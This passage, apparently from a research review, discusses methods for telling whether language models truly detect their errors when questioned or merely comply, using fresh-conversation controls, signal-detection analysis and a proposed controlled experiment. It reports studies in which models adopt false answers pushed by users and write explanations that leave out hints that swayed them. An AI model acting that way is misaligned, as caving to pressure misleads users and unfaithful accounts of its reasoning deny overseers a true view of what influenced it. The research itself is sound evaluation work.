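In another test, Tao and colleagues told models which answers were wrong. Even guessing among the other three options would then correct a third of the wrong answers. Some models did better than a random reshuffling of answers, and others did worse.

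Further rounds give the model more chances to correct its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29 per cent of its wrong solutions in one attempt and 61 per cent within three rounds.

### Fresh conversations and new problems

Asking the original question in fresh conversations shows how the model answers without the questioner's influence. If it is usually right, its first mistake was probably a slip that any second attempt could have fixed. If it is usually wrong, the questioning contributed to the correction.

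The same check can show whether a model that has adopted a false answer can still give the right one. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) chose factual questions that models had answered correctly in two wordings. A user then pushed a false answer for up to four turns, and they saved the conversation as soon as the model adopted that answer. From that point, they tested separate copies of the model with and without the earlier conversation.

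Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looked similarly compliant at first, adopting the false answer to 96 and 92.5 per cent of these questions respectively. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama mostly stayed with the false answer and was right only 8 per cent of the time, while the DeepSeek model was right every time. In a fresh conversation, Llama was right 89 per cent of the time and the DeepSeek model 87 per cent.

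The wording of the final question also differed between these conditions. A stricter comparison kept the wording the same for 46 cases in which Llama had given in. Llama was right in 16 of them with the full conversation and in 42 when the researchers replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral reply. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested this way showed no reliable difference.

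A model often doesn't return to its original behaviour after a user retracts a false claim. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested seven open models on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations. The user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then said it had been wrong. By a strict standard based on answer probabilities, this retraction restored the original behaviour in only two combinations. Asking the model to verify the facts restored it in three, and deleting the earlier conversation restored it in all 14. The deleted text included the model's own replies, so the lasting effect may come partly from consistency with what it had already said.

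Asking again in a fresh conversation also discards good corrections. When a model had changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question twice in fresh conversations and returned an answer only if the two replies agreed. This eliminated the false answers that had persisted (two in 200), but when the user's correction had been valid, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero.

Experimenters can also ask the model for a private answer during the conversation. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) did this in group discussions where some of the models argued for a false claim. Among models that held the true answer but publicly endorsed the claim, 40 per cent privately gave the false answer after that round, compared with 2 per cent of those that publicly corrected it. So most models that conceded publicly had not changed their private answer. The rate may have been higher among these models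 because conceding made a later change more likely, or because they were already less sure.

A related problem tests whether the model can reuse the reason for a correction. The new problem needs a different answer, so that the model can't solve it by copying the corrected one. After the bouncing ball problem, for example, the teachers could have made downward velocity positive, so that both slopes would be positive. Another copy of the model should get the new problem without the earlier dialogue, to check whether the model could have solved it anyway.

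### Sensitivity and readiness to change

A model can correct more answers because it is better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or only because it is readier to change any answer. Signal-detection analysis, a method from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the model some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the model changes the answer when this evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how far apart the evidence for wrong and right answers lies on average, in standard deviations. If *c* is the correction rate and *k* the caving rate, then

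*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*k*)

threshold = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*k*)]

where *z* converts a proportion to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A model that changes right and wrong answers equally often has a sensitivity of 0, and a lower threshold means that it changes answers more readily.

Lee published correction and caving rates for Qwen3-4B with short and long replies to a challenge. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates and do not appear in Lee's paper.

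| Reply limit (tokens) | Correction rate (%) | Caving rate (%) | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 12.3 | 8.4 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 1,024 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

For long replies, *z*(0.432) is −0.17 and *z*(0.136) is −1.10, so the sensitivity is 0.93. At this sensitivity, a randomly chosen wrong answer would show more evidence of error than a randomly chosen right one about 74 per cent of the time. With short replies, the figure is 56 per cent, not much better than chance. Given the numbers of questions, the margins of error are about 0.2, so the difference in sensitivity between long and short replies is unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold was also lower with long replies, so the model was both better at telling wrong answers from right ones and more likely to change its answers in general.

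However, the correction rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a model changes 30 per cent of all its answers to four-option questions, picking one of the other three options at random. It changes 30 per cent of its right answers but corrects only 10 per cent of its wrong ones. The formula gives a sensitivity of −0.76, although the model is equally likely to change right and wrong answers. Lee's rates therefore probably understate how well Qwen3-4B chose which answers to change. Part of the improvement with long replies may also come from better corrections rather than better detection. An experiment on detection should count every changed answer, whether or not the new one is right.

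High sensitivity is evidence against pure compliance, but it doesn't show that the model found its mistakes. A model that ignored its first answer and solved the problem again would also change wrong answers more often than right ones, as long as it tended to repeat its right answers.

The method's assumptions hold only approximately for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to affect only the threshold also changed sensitivity by 0.14 on average, so small differences in sensitivity may mean little.

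The analysis can show what training has changed. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained models partly on requests from people seeking validation, which lowered the models' threshold for agreeing with anyone. The trained models more often took the side of people who had been at fault in a conflict, which on its own would look like worse judgement, but they also sided more often with people who had not been at fault, and their sensitivity did not fall.

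Something similar may happen when developers make models resist users. Shapira and colleagues made frontier models less willing to adopt a user's answer. The drop in answers adopted from users had a correlation of 0.87 with the drop in answers adopted from a reliable source.

### The model's own explanation

Asking the model why it changed its answer is not a reliable substitute for these controls, because a model's explanation often leaves out what influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

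Reasoning models write much longer explanations, but these also often omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two such models hints about the answers to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 40 to 90 per cent. When a user's suggestion had changed their answer, these models acknowledged it in 54 per cent of cases.

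Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that is closer to guided questioning because some of its hints were helpful. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. A model that reaches the right answer with a tutor's help may therefore be especially unlikely to mention that help.

The reasoning a model writes before its reply is more informative than the reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined about 10,500 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55 per cent of cases, in both the reasoning and the reply in 32 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent. However, Young searched only for keywords, and a model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting to relying on it.

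A model's explanations can be unreliable even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, though less of it in reasoning models. When a model says it found an error, experimenters still need to test whether it would say the same about a correct step.

### Which studies used which controls

The table compares some of the main studies. Many of them had other aims, so a dash doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. "Misleading cue" means a wrong suggested answer or a pointer to the wrong step.

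| Study | Right answers | Misleading cue | Blind questioner | Fault named | Plain statement | Equal computation | Fresh conversation or new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregorcic and colleagues, trainee teachers | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Tyen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
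| Lee | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Huang and Zhang | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| VanLehn and colleagues, human students | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Only the study of human students compared asking questions with plainly stating the same information. Dubois and colleagues compared questions with statements for models, but they measured whether the models agreed with users, not whether they corrected mistakes.

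### An experiment with all the controls

Researchers could start with 500 mathematics problems that a model solves about half the time. They would collect one right and one wrong solution to each, so that both kinds come from equally hard problems, and mark the first faulty step in every wrong solution.

A program would then ask about one step in each solution, using fixed wording such as "Does line 4 follow from line 3?" and no follow-up questions, so that the questioning could not reveal which answers were wrong. It would ask about the faulty step in half of the wrong solutions, and about a sound step in the other half and in all the right solutions.

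Other copies of the model would instead read a plain statement, such as "Line 4 may or may not follow from line 3", or use the same number of tokens to solve the problem again. Before revising, the model would name a faulty step or report that there was none. Some copies would skip this report, because having to name a fault could prompt a check. Afterwards, the researchers would ask the original question in a fresh conversation and give the model a related problem with a different answer.

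The three main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Asked about a faulty step | Asked about a sound step | Compared with solving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Names the fault and repairs it | Keeps the step | More accurate |
| Compliance | Withdraws the step | Withdraws it about as often | No more accurate |
| Solving again | Often corrects the answer without naming the fault | Corrects wrong answers about as often | About as accurate |

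A model could both detect errors and comply, so the researchers would estimate how much each contributes. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the margin of error for sensitivity would be about 0.2. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several wordings. When Dutta and colleagues replaced their standard challenge with twelve others, the share of false answers that models adopted fell by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.
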